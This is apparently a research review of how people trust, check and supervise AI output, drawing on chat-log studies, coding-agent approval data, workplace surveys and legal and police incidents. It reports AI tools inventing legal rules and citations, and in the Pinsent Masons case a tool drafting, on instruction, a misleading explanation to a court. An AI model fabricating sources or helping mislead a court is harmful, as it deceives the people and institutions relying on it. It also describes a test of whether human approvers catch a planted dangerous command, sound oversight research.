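Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that in 79% of the AI's failures, users gave no overt sign of a problem. This doesn't mean that the users believed the wrong answers, since some may have noticed the problem and left. Replacing the original answers with ones from three newer models made failures much rarer, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible in this sense. Their invisibility is partly a prediction, because the users never saw the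 new answers.

A few users later tell the AI that they acted on its output. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs or acted against their own values because of the AI. Some users, for example, regretted sending a personal message that Claude had drafted. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), and signs of regretted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people may never realise that they were misled and seldom return to report it.

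Among conversations with at least a moderate risk of such harm, the signs were more common when users treated Claude as an authority. That fits the idea that trust leads to action, although an AI model rated both the user's attitude and the harm from the same text. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than average, so a company that judged its assistant by user ratings could miss the problem or make it worse.

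### Finished-looking output

People may question an AI less when its output looks complete. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 Claude.ai conversations, 1,209 of which produced an artifact such as a document, code or an interactive tool. The table shows how much more or less often users did certain things in those conversations.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
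|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Asked for further refinements | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Across the whole sample, users who asked for refinements were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. In conversations with artifacts, users questioned Claude's reasoning less often, even though they asked for refinements more often.

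Anthropic suggests that a polished output may discourage questions, and offers two other explanations. Accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as the design of a web page, and users may test their code or show a draft to colleagues outside the chat. The conversations aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If polish is responsible, users would ask fewer questions about a neatly formatted list of customers than about the same names in a chat reply.

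### Supervising coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its logs record actions as well as words, so they come closer to showing reliance. Anthropic has published several analyses of its agent, Claude Code. The company profits when people delegate more to Claude Code, outsiders can't inspect most of the data, and Anthropic's models did much of the classification.

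Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for problems.

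That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The program asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting a setting they never liked. The experienced group is also unusual. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared the following February, so users needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who distrusted the agent would probably have stopped using it long before then.

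More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. Users have less reason to interrupt an agent that stops for approval at every step than one that runs freely. In a large sample, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Independent data gives a similar rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the saved project. These users didn't accept everything, but they were early adopters working on public projects, and programmers can often see that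 code is wrong by running it.

Faults that don't show when the code runs may be harder to catch. Users kept 65% of the code in sessions where agents wrote practically all of it, compared with 56% where people and agents wrote it together. Yet a security scanner found more new vulnerabilities in the sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, 0.47 per thousand lines compared with 0.15. Users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, which suggests they were mostly objecting to other problems. However, the two kinds of session may involve different projects, and a scanner can raise false alarms.

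Greater delegation can also be a sign of skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, in which people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent typically took five actions per instruction from a novice and 12 per instruction from an expert. Novices' sessions met the strictest test of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. The test relied on evidence in the session, such as passing software tests, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone went on to use the work.

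### Approving almost everything

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. This rate doesn't show whether they read the requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in a thousand were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they pay attention to at least some of what it shows them.

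To test attention directly, a research firm slipped one clearly dangerous command into a coding session for each of 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people learn to stop reading after a long run of harmless requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

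The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic published the result when it made the automatic check the default for many customers. The test counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones each method would have blocked. Still, it is strong evidence that asking for approval at every step can produce a record of human oversight when very little oversight took place.

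### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed workplace record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it goes into the product.

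| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

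The number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled about 310. On that scale, pull requests with no human reviewer rose from 11 to roughly 99, and reviews with written comments rose from 39 to about 65. People were therefore reviewing more than before, but not nearly enough to keep up.

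The study contains no evidence that this happened because developers had come to trust AI more. They had a target based on the number of merged changes, and reviewers had twice as much to read. Within the same month, a developer's AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than the same developer's other pull requests, so reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written work less scrutiny than other work.

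### What reverts can show

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. Reverts did not become a larger share of pull requests as AI use grew, and across the company their share fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't establish that quality held up.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The revert rate can therefore stay the same while faults become more common. Suppose 10% of changes contain a fault and a fifth of those are reverted, which gives a revert rate of 2%. If the share with faults rises to 16%, but AI makes repairs so easy that only one in eight of those is reverted, the rate is still 2%. The revert rate also misses undiscovered security holes and code that works but is hard to maintain. When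 output is growing quickly, dividing this month's reverts by this month's changes understates the rate, because the reverts undo changes made earlier, when there were fewer.

He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use seen in April 2026, developers made 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, which is a reason for some concern. The records don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. But in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the code base, which is some evidence against a large increase in new errors.

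The role of review is just as uncertain. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, human review may have caught few faults to begin with, or more faults may have got through and not yet surfaced. Any of these would leave the revert rate flat. The company could have distinguished between them by having people carefully review a random sample of pull requests and counting the faults they found.

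Human review of code varies widely in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software. In these organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical rate for those with a trace was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. In the projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from people with little stake in the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI.

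### The missing study

The best test of the vendors' claim would be a study of an organisation that introduced data or output governance in stages and measured reliance and errors before and after each one. No such study has been found, though companies may have run some privately. The 802-developer study comes closest, because automated review is a form of output governance and the study's records begin before its use spread. But automated review reached the whole company at about the same time as the output target and new AI tools, so its effect can't be separated from theirs.

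The broadband company could run the missing study with its sales teams. Managers would record their own prediction for each customer, see the assistant's, and then decide. The company would first correct the records for a random half of the teams without announcing it, to measure the effect of better data alone. Once every team had the better data, the company would show the "verified data" mark to a random half. Any difference between those two halves would then come from the mark, and no team would see a false mark.

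Such a study would have to be large. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 75% to 65%, the company would need about 330 cases in each group in which the manager was right and the assistant wrong. If the two disagree about one customer in five, and the manager is right in 40% of those disagreements, that takes roughly 4,000 predictions per group, and more if each manager tends to decide the same way every time. The company would also have to avoid calling some of the named customers, because a successful call makes a correct prediction look wrong.

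## Surveys of trust, governance and checking

In a survey, unlike in logs, the same people can report what they do with AI, how much they trust it and what they think of the rules that govern it. Researchers usually collect these answers only once, so the answers can show that trust and governance are correlated but not whether one causes the other.

### The Melbourne and KPMG study

The largest such survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries completed its online questionnaire. Each country's sample had about 1,000 people and broadly matched its adult population by age, gender and region. The 32,352 respondents with jobs also answered questions about AI at work. The survey is the fourth in a series that began in Australia in 2020, and apparently still the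 latest, so its figures reflect people's experience of AI systems from about two years ago.

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance, helped pay for the study, but University of Melbourne researchers ran it independently. In Melbourne Business School's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), a KPMG executive connects the findings to the firm's "Trusted AI" approach, which aims to make trust "not only tangible but measurable for clients".

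The survey asked how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output, share information with it and trust it. By this measure, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, and 53% of employees were willing to trust it for work. More people (58%) considered AI systems trustworthy, and confidence was higher in the systems' technical ability (65%) than in their safety and ethics (52%). The questions about reliance measure willingness, not behaviour.

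### Belief in safeguards

Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to find out what distinguishes people who trust AI from people who don't. It compares four possible influences:

| Influence | Weight in predicting trust |
|---|---|
| Belief that safeguards are adequate, and confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI | 0.62 |
| Expected benefits of AI | 0.23 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 |
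| Perceived risks of AI | −0.08 |

Each weight compares people who are alike on the other three influences. For someone whose belief in safeguards and institutions is one standard deviation above average (about the 84th percentile) but who is otherwise average, the model predicts trust 0.62 standard deviations above average (about the 73rd percentile). For someone who is above average by the same amount only in AI literacy, it predicts trust at about the 54th percentile. Trust in turn predicted how far people accept and approve of the use of AI, with a weight of 0.43.

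The study measured belief in safeguards, not the safeguards themselves, so it is weaker support than it appears for the vendors' claim that governance raises trust. Although 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, 43% considered current safeguards adequate. Even if everyone who knew of a rule was in that 43%, about a quarter of all respondents approved of the safeguards without knowing of any rule.

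People covered by the EU AI Act were no more likely to consider regulation adequate than people in other advanced economies. This is weak evidence of how the Act affects opinion, because its first obligations began to apply in February 2025, just after the survey ended.

The weight of 0.62 probably overstates how closely belief in safeguards and trust are related. One statement about safeguards was that there are enough "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is almost a question about trust. The measure also includes confidence in universities, hospitals, governments and companies to use AI in the public interest, so the weight reflects more than belief in safeguards. The model also pools all 47 countries. People in emerging economies were more positive about both safeguards and AI, and 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Some of the relationship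 may therefore come from other differences between countries, including how readily people agree with survey statements.

Belief in safeguards helps to predict who trusts AI, but it doesn't explain why trust fell in the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in late 2022. If belief in safeguards drives trust, the two should rise and fall together, but the average rating of safeguards was 4.0 out of 7 in both surveys, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. In South Korea, the rating of safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0, the largest increase in any of these countries, and willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. Across the 17 countries, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.3 between the two changes, which could easily be chance with so few countries.

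The study calls the four influences "drivers" of trust, but its notes on method state that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred". People may trust AI because they believe in the safeguards, or they may assume good safeguards exist because they already trust AI.

### Trust, use and checking at work

Two more models cover employees whose organisations use AI. One predicts how often they deliberately use AI at work. The other predicts critical engagement, which includes how often they verify and evaluate AI output and consider the tool's limitations.

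| Predictor | Weight for frequency of use | Weight for critical engagement |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| AI strategy, culture and support for literacy | 0.23 | No detectable effect |
| Benefits of AI for performance | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Responsible AI governance | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trust in AI at work | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Negative effects of AI at work | −0.05 | 0.06 |

Governance here again means what employees believe about their employer, such as whether it monitors its AI systems, protects data and makes someone accountable. Even executives can be wrong about this. Gillespie and colleagues cite the 2024 Responsible AI Index, in which most executives thought their AI systems followed responsible AI principles but fewer than a third had put the practices in place.

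**Trust and use.** Employees who trusted AI more used it more often, with a correlation of 0.46, but trust's weight falls to 0.05 once the model accounts for the other predictors. At that weight, raising an employee's trust from average to the 84th percentile would raise their use only from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. This may be because people who know a lot about AI tend both to trust it and to use it, and trust itself adds little.

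But the model may adjust for too much. Its literacy questions ask whether people can use AI skilfully in their daily work, which they learn partly by using it. If trust leads people to try AI and practice makes them skilled, comparing only equally skilled people hides part of the effect of trust. The true effect probably lies between the weight of 0.05 and the correlation of 0.46.

The reasons people gave for avoiding AI also suggest that distrust is a minor obstacle. About 27% of employees never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools weren't helpful, required or used for their work, and 12% said they didn't trust the tools, so about 3% of all employees avoided AI at work partly because of distrust. This figure leaves out people who use AI but reject its answers, and neither model measures reliance on particular outputs.

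Employees who trusted AI more reported less critical engagement. This fits the fact-checking experiment, where more trusting people said they used the evidence less. Trust may lead people to check less, or checking may reveal errors that reduce their trust. Checking less isn't always a mistake, because people who trust their AI more may be using better AI. The survey doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whose trust was justified.

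The two weights for governance are small. They suggest that employees who see more governance use AI slightly less often and slightly more carefully, as they might if the rules excluded some uses. The negative weight for use is uncertain, though, because employees answered the questions about strategy, literacy and governance in very similar ways, which makes their effects hard to separate. It also describes a difference between employees who rate their employer's strategy and culture equally, so it doesn't show that introducing governance would reduce use.

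The weight of 0.11 for critical engagement leaves out any effect that governance has by raising trust, because the model holds trust constant. Suppose that believing in governance raised trust at work by 0.62 standard deviations, the weight for safeguards and institutions in the general model. The extra trust would then lower critical engagement by about 0.15 (0.62 × 0.24), more than cancelling the gain of 0.11. The two effects would balance if governance raised trust by about 0.46 standard deviations. The real figure for workplaces may be lower, and the weights may not reflect causes at all. But governance that directly encourages checking could still leave staff checking less, because it also raises their trust.

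### More use, less trust

The two surveys of the same 17 countries bracket the release of ChatGPT, which came out just after the first.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who said their organisation used AI | 34% | 71% |
| Employees who used AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Average trust in AI at work (out of 7) | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Average rating of the employer's support for AI and its responsible use (out of 7) | 4.5 | 4.3 |

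In Brazil, the share of employees who trusted AI at work fell from 77% to 56%, while the share who used it rose from 77% to 85%. The United States was an exception to the fall in trust. Trust there rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.2, while use rose from 37% to 66%.

Trust fell while overall use rose, so greater trust can't explain the increase. Better and more accessible tools are a likelier explanation. Pressure to keep up may also have contributed, as 48% of employees in the full 2024 sample worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. Trust could still matter, since use might have risen faster if trust had not fallen.

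Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people encountered errors and adjusted their trust to match what AI can do. That is plausible, but showing that trust became better calibrated would require a measure of how trustworthy AI was in each year. AI improved a great deal between the surveys, and people may have had quite different systems in mind when they answered. Each survey also questioned different people.

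Much of this use bypasses the employer's controls. In the full 2024 sample, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided, with some using both. If the sales manager at the broadband company pastes customer records into a public chatbot, the controls on the company's own assistant don't improve the answer. 57% of employees said they had concealed their use of AI or presented AI-generated content as their own, so colleagues may act on AI output without knowing that AI produced it.

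### Relying on output without evaluating it

In the survey, 66% of employees who used AI had at some point relied on its output at work without evaluating it. This includes 24% who had done so only rarely and 42% who had done so sometimes or more often. Melbourne Business School's announcement omits this distinction and makes the behaviour sound like a habit, saying that many employees "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)".

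In the same survey, 56% of employees said that they always, or most of the time, verify the accuracy of AI output before using it. Many of them could also be among the 66% who have relied on output without evaluating it, because someone who checks nine outputs in ten still uses the tenth unchecked. Skipping the check may be sensible when little depends on the output, as with a list of titles for a presentation.

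In the same survey, 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, a figure that also includes people who had done so only rarely. The survey gives no comparison with mistakes in work done without AI. The true shares may be higher for both questions, since people tend to under-report behaviour that makes them look careless.

Lack of time, rather than trust, may explain why some AI outputs go unchecked. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless or inappropriate use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31.

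### Rule-breaking where rules exist

Employees who used AI also said whether they had broken company rules with it, for example by uploading sensitive company information to a public tool. Such behaviour was most common where rules existed.

| Employer's position on generative AI | Employees who reported such behaviour |
|---|---|
| Bans it | 67% |
| Has a policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee doesn't know | 38% |
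| Has no policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that a policy doesn't guarantee compliance, which is clearly right. They also conclude that outright bans may be ineffective, but that doesn't follow, because the percentages leave out employees who don't use AI, including anyone who stopped because of a ban.

Suppose two companies have 100 employees each. One has no AI policy, and 60 people use AI, 20 of whom (33%) upload sensitive information. The other bans AI, and only 15 people use it, 10 of whom (67%) upload sensitive information. The ban has doubled the rate among users but halved the number of people uploading sensitive information.

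What counts as a violation also depends on the employer's policy. Any use of generative AI breaks the rules where an employer bans it, but where there is no policy, employees have few rules to break. Employees who have read a policy may also be more likely to recognise that they have violated it.

Employees' use of AI could also lead companies to adopt policies. A company may write one after discovering that staff have uploaded customer data, or because staff already use AI heavily. Frequent users have more opportunities to break a rule and more reason to know that it exists. The researchers adjusted for frequency of use when comparing age groups and industries, but report the policy figures as unadjusted percentages. Differences between industries are a less likely explanation, because careless or inappropriate use did not differ between industries after the adjustment.

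Executives describe similar behaviour among employees. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) also reports that 91% of executive leaders say their organisations have such policies. The 79% is a share of executives, not employees. An executive who knows of three employees in a thousand working around a policy could truthfully say that employees do so.

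### Trained staff check more and less

Another surprising result concerns training. Employees with AI training reported more critical engagement than those without it, but also more careless or inappropriate use:

| | With AI training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Engage critically most of the time or always | 53% | 40% |
| Report careless or inappropriate use | 63% | 46% |

Both results could be true of the same people, because the first row measures a habit while the second includes people who behave this way only rarely. Suppose one employee uses AI 200 times a year and checks 95% of the outputs, while another uses it five times and checks 60%. The first employee is more careful but leaves ten outputs unchecked, compared with two for the second.

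The researchers adjusted for how often people use AI when they compared careless use. But their top category, daily use, ranges from using AI once on most days to using it many times a day, so the adjustment may not remove the whole effect of frequency. Training may also give people the confidence to use AI for more kinds of work, including some that it does badly.

People who choose to take AI training may already be more enthusiastic about AI. The survey's definition of training also ranges from informal learning to university courses in subjects such as computer science, and much of this may have nothing to do with checking output. The results therefore can't show whether teaching staff to check output would work.

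### What people say would raise their trust

The survey also found that, overall, 83% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if certain governance assurances were in place. The most popular was a right to opt out of having their data used (86%), and the least popular was assurance by an independent third party (74%). The figure for monitoring accuracy and reliability was 84%.

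Gillespie and colleagues conclude that such mechanisms can be key to strengthening trust. But agreeing with a survey statement is easy, and few people would say that monitoring for errors makes them trust a system less. The figure for agreement includes people who only "somewhat agree", and "more willing" can mean only slightly more willing. Most of the mechanisms scored almost the same, which suggests that many people were expressing general approval rather than judging how each one would affect them.

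People are also poor at predicting what will change their minds. In the robo-adviser experiment, neither a certificate nor a mathematical proof raised trust, although labels did in other experiments. The 83% figure is evidence that people want these protections, which is a good reason to provide them, but not that the protections would raise trust. The most popular assurance, a right to opt out of data collection, also gives no information about whether an answer is correct.

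Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the share of people in the 17 countries who said assurance would raise their trust in AI grew from 72% to 80%, while willingness to rely on AI fell. People may want more assurance because they trust AI less.

### Informatica's trust paradox

Informatica's *New Global CDO Report Reveals Data Governance and AI Literacy as Key* (2026) gives the survey figures behind the company's "trust paradox". Of 600 data leaders in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, 65% believe most or nearly all of their employees trust the data they use for AI, while 57% call data reliability a key barrier to moving AI projects from trials into production.

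The employees did not take part in the survey. If the leaders' estimates were all wrong in the same direction, perhaps because staff rarely complain about data to the person responsible for it, surveying more leaders would not correct the error. The question was also about trust in the data, not trust in an AI's conclusions from it.

The two findings may not conflict. Employees may trust the data behind the AI tools they already use, while leaders worry about data for projects that haven't launched. But if there is a paradox, it weakens the argument that companies need governance to create trust. Employees would already trust the data, possibly more than they should, and governance would help by making the data reliable enough to justify that trust.

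The survey also found that 76% of leaders thought their company's AI governance did not "completely keep pace" with employees' use of AI. That wording groups companies that are slightly behind with those that have almost no governance. In Informatica's survey, 86% of companies plan to spend more on data management in 2026, and Informatica would profit from that increase.

### Executives' trust in AI

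Workiva, whose chief information officer made the argument that opened this discussion, also surveyed executives in 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Australian executives trust AI despite audit error findings*, reports that 79% of the Australian executives surveyed were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. In the same survey, 21% said internal audits had discovered AI errors that reached board members or people outside the company.

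These figures don't show that executives keep trusting AI after learning of its errors, as the headline suggests. The 79% who were confident and the 21% whose companies had found such errors in an audit could be entirely different people, since the two figures add up to exactly 100%. To show that executives ignored the errors, we would need to know how confident the 21% were. An audit that finds errors may also be a sign of better oversight, since a company that never checks won't find any.

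A survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company, asked a more demanding question. In August 2026, it surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, gives the shares who said they trusted AI more than their own judgment:

| | People surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgment |
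|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Other staff | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Executives were twice as likely as ordinary staff to say they trusted AI more than themselves, a difference far too large to be chance. The two-point gap between executives and managers is within the margin of error. About 24% of the whole sample said they trusted AI more than themselves, and they were a minority at every level.

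The Charter report interprets the result as "cognitive offloading", or using AI to reduce mental effort, and its co-authors write that executives do this "more than anyone". The answers to the trust question don't establish that, because managers were at least as likely as executives to prefer AI's judgment, and a person can trust AI's judgment and still think hard about a decision.

Executives and ordinary staff do different kinds of work, which may explain part of the gap. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, told Peck that AI is good at executive summaries but not necessarily at the specific problems that ordinary staff face. Executives also make decisions in many fields where they aren't experts. An executive may be right to trust AI more than their own knowledge of tax law, even if a tax specialist in the same company may be right to trust their own knowledge more.

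As Peck notes, the survey didn't measure whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions. If they do, misplaced trust could do more damage at the top of a company than lower down, because an executive's decision affects more people and fewer colleagues can overrule it.

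## Case reports of people acting on wrong output

When wrong AI output causes public embarrassment, courts, inspectors and the organisations involved sometimes reconstruct what happened. Their accounts can show whom each person relied on and which checks they skipped. In all five cases below, rules or professional duties already required someone to check.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

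In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on its system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it under a contract worth about A$440,000. Fortune (2025) reports that the report contained invented quotations attributed to a federal judge and cited works by legal and software experts that don't exist.

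The academic Christopher Rudge found these errors, which neither Deloitte nor the department (DEWR) had caught, and the Australian Financial Review reported his findings in August. Emails released by DEWR show that it heard about the problem from a journalist and gave Deloitte until the end of the day to respond. The news site Region reported that Deloitte removed more than a dozen errors, and CFO Dive reported that it refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

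According to the press article in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted on its own cloud system. The client's control over that system can protect confidential data, but it does not prevent the tool from citing studies that do not exist.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. If so, the findings did not depend on the sources cited for them. Rudge objected that Deloitte had used AI for a "core analytical task". The department acted on the report in that it paid for it and published it, but there is no evidence that the errors changed a decision about anyone's benefits.

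### An insolvency rule that didn't exist

The best-documented case involves Pinsent Masons, a large law firm. The court obtained 59 pages of a lawyer's chats with an AI tool, and the judge, Mullen (2026), describes them in detail in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*. In March 2026, the firm asked the High Court in London to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else and release the practitioner from liability for them. Mullen asked what power the court had to grant the release in the cases that were liquidations.

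A junior lawyer put the question to a tool the firm was piloting. The tool wrongly cited a rule about access to court files. When the lawyer suggested rule 12.37 instead, the tool's next answer called that rule relevant and cited a nonexistent paragraph as expressly giving the court this power. The lawyer then asked for the exact text, and the tool produced wording for the paragraph, with a warning that it might be wrong and advice to check it on the government's legislation website.

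The lawyer emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed her colleague had found something she had missed. The partner in charge read the draft letter to the court, accepted the quotation as genuine and replied that it looked "good to go". The senior associate then reviewed the letter only briefly because the partner had already checked it.

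The lawyer went back to the tool before sending the letter. The tool failed to look up the rule, and its reply again included advice to check the wording, with an estimate that this would take a few minutes. The lawyer removed the quotation marks and sent the letter nine minutes later.

Mullen knew this part of the rules and was surprised to read of such a clear power. Checks of the legislation website and a textbook, along with a word search, showed that the text did not exist. When the court asked for an explanation, the lawyer pasted the real rule into the tool and got a recommendation to admit the error frankly. After further instructions from the lawyer, the tool generated a reply claiming that the words had been a summary, not a quotation. The senior associate approved that letter too.

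The firm's AI policy required users to fact-check all output and a qualified person to check client work, but the senior associate said she had not known at the time that AI could invent material.

The clients moved to another law firm. Pinsent Masons paid their extra costs, reported itself to the solicitors' regulator and began adding safeguards on the use of AI. Mullen suggested that an honest first reply and an apology might have ended the matter, apart from costs. The judgment makes no final findings of fact, and the junior lawyer had not given evidence.

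Mullen thought the lawyer might have had "a misguided faith in the AI", so this case comes closest of the five to showing trust in AI leading to action. But the lawyer also repeatedly asked the tool for the exact wording and its source, which suggests some doubt. In Biswas and Lin's study of conversations, such requests would count as scrutiny. The lawyer still apparently didn't look at the rule itself until the court had challenged the quotation.

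### Errors that got past a citation review

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had more controls than Pinsent Masons. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks whether they do. It also has an AI policy and a separate process for reviewing citations. Yet an emergency motion it filed in a bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026 contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

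The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted the errors. Andrew Dietderich, a senior Sullivan & Cromwell partner, then wrote to the judge that lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed the errors, some of which were at least partly human mistakes. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more AI errors. Training and a second review did not prevent these errors, although nobody outside the firm knows how many others they had prevented.

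### A near miss at the Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, cited two invented cases when it opposed two men's appeals against extradition to Romania. A junior barrister repeated them in another document. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that nobody identified the cases as invented at the permission stage, when the court decides whether an appeal can go ahead.

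The next document, the skeleton argument, did not rely on the two cases, according to the Law Gazette. The errors were discovered before the hearing, and the judge said they did not affect the ruling. This is the closest any of these organisations came to stopping an error in time, but by then the invented cases had appeared in two court documents.

*CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, in Legal Futures, reports that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) blamed the hallucinated cases on "human error in the failure to verify the authorities" and carried out a full internal review. Soon afterwards, in November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited another case that did not exist (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*). Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

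The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Someone who reads such an answer may not think of it as using AI, and a policy that covers only approved AI tools would not cover such searches.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety group run by Birmingham City Council on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October, the group decided that no Maccabi fans should attend. The police then wrote a report for the group's next meeting, on 24 October, and cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that a member of the force told inspectors the false reference came from a search with Microsoft Copilot.

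The invented match can't have caused the original decision, because the report came eight days later. AI may still have contributed through a letter about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, which a police commander sent to the group on 10 October. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee's report on its parliamentary inquiry, found that some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search. Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces, found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the 16 October meeting, but thought these inaccuracies would have influenced the commanders' recommendation. The police also had real reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves.

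Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the 24 October report, and AI doesn't explain all of them. The report said, for example, that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". It also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, when the one person known to have ended up in the water was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force. If so, officers accepted the claims because they fitted what they already believed about the fans, and might have accepted them from any source.

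The force had a dedicated intelligence structure to validate such material, but some of the report bypassed it. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, didn't know about it. He told MPs in December and again in January that the invented match had not come from AI, then wrote to correct himself. The Home Affairs Committee found that the safety group had not challenged the police enough. The group could have compared the police account with public records of the Amsterdam disorder.

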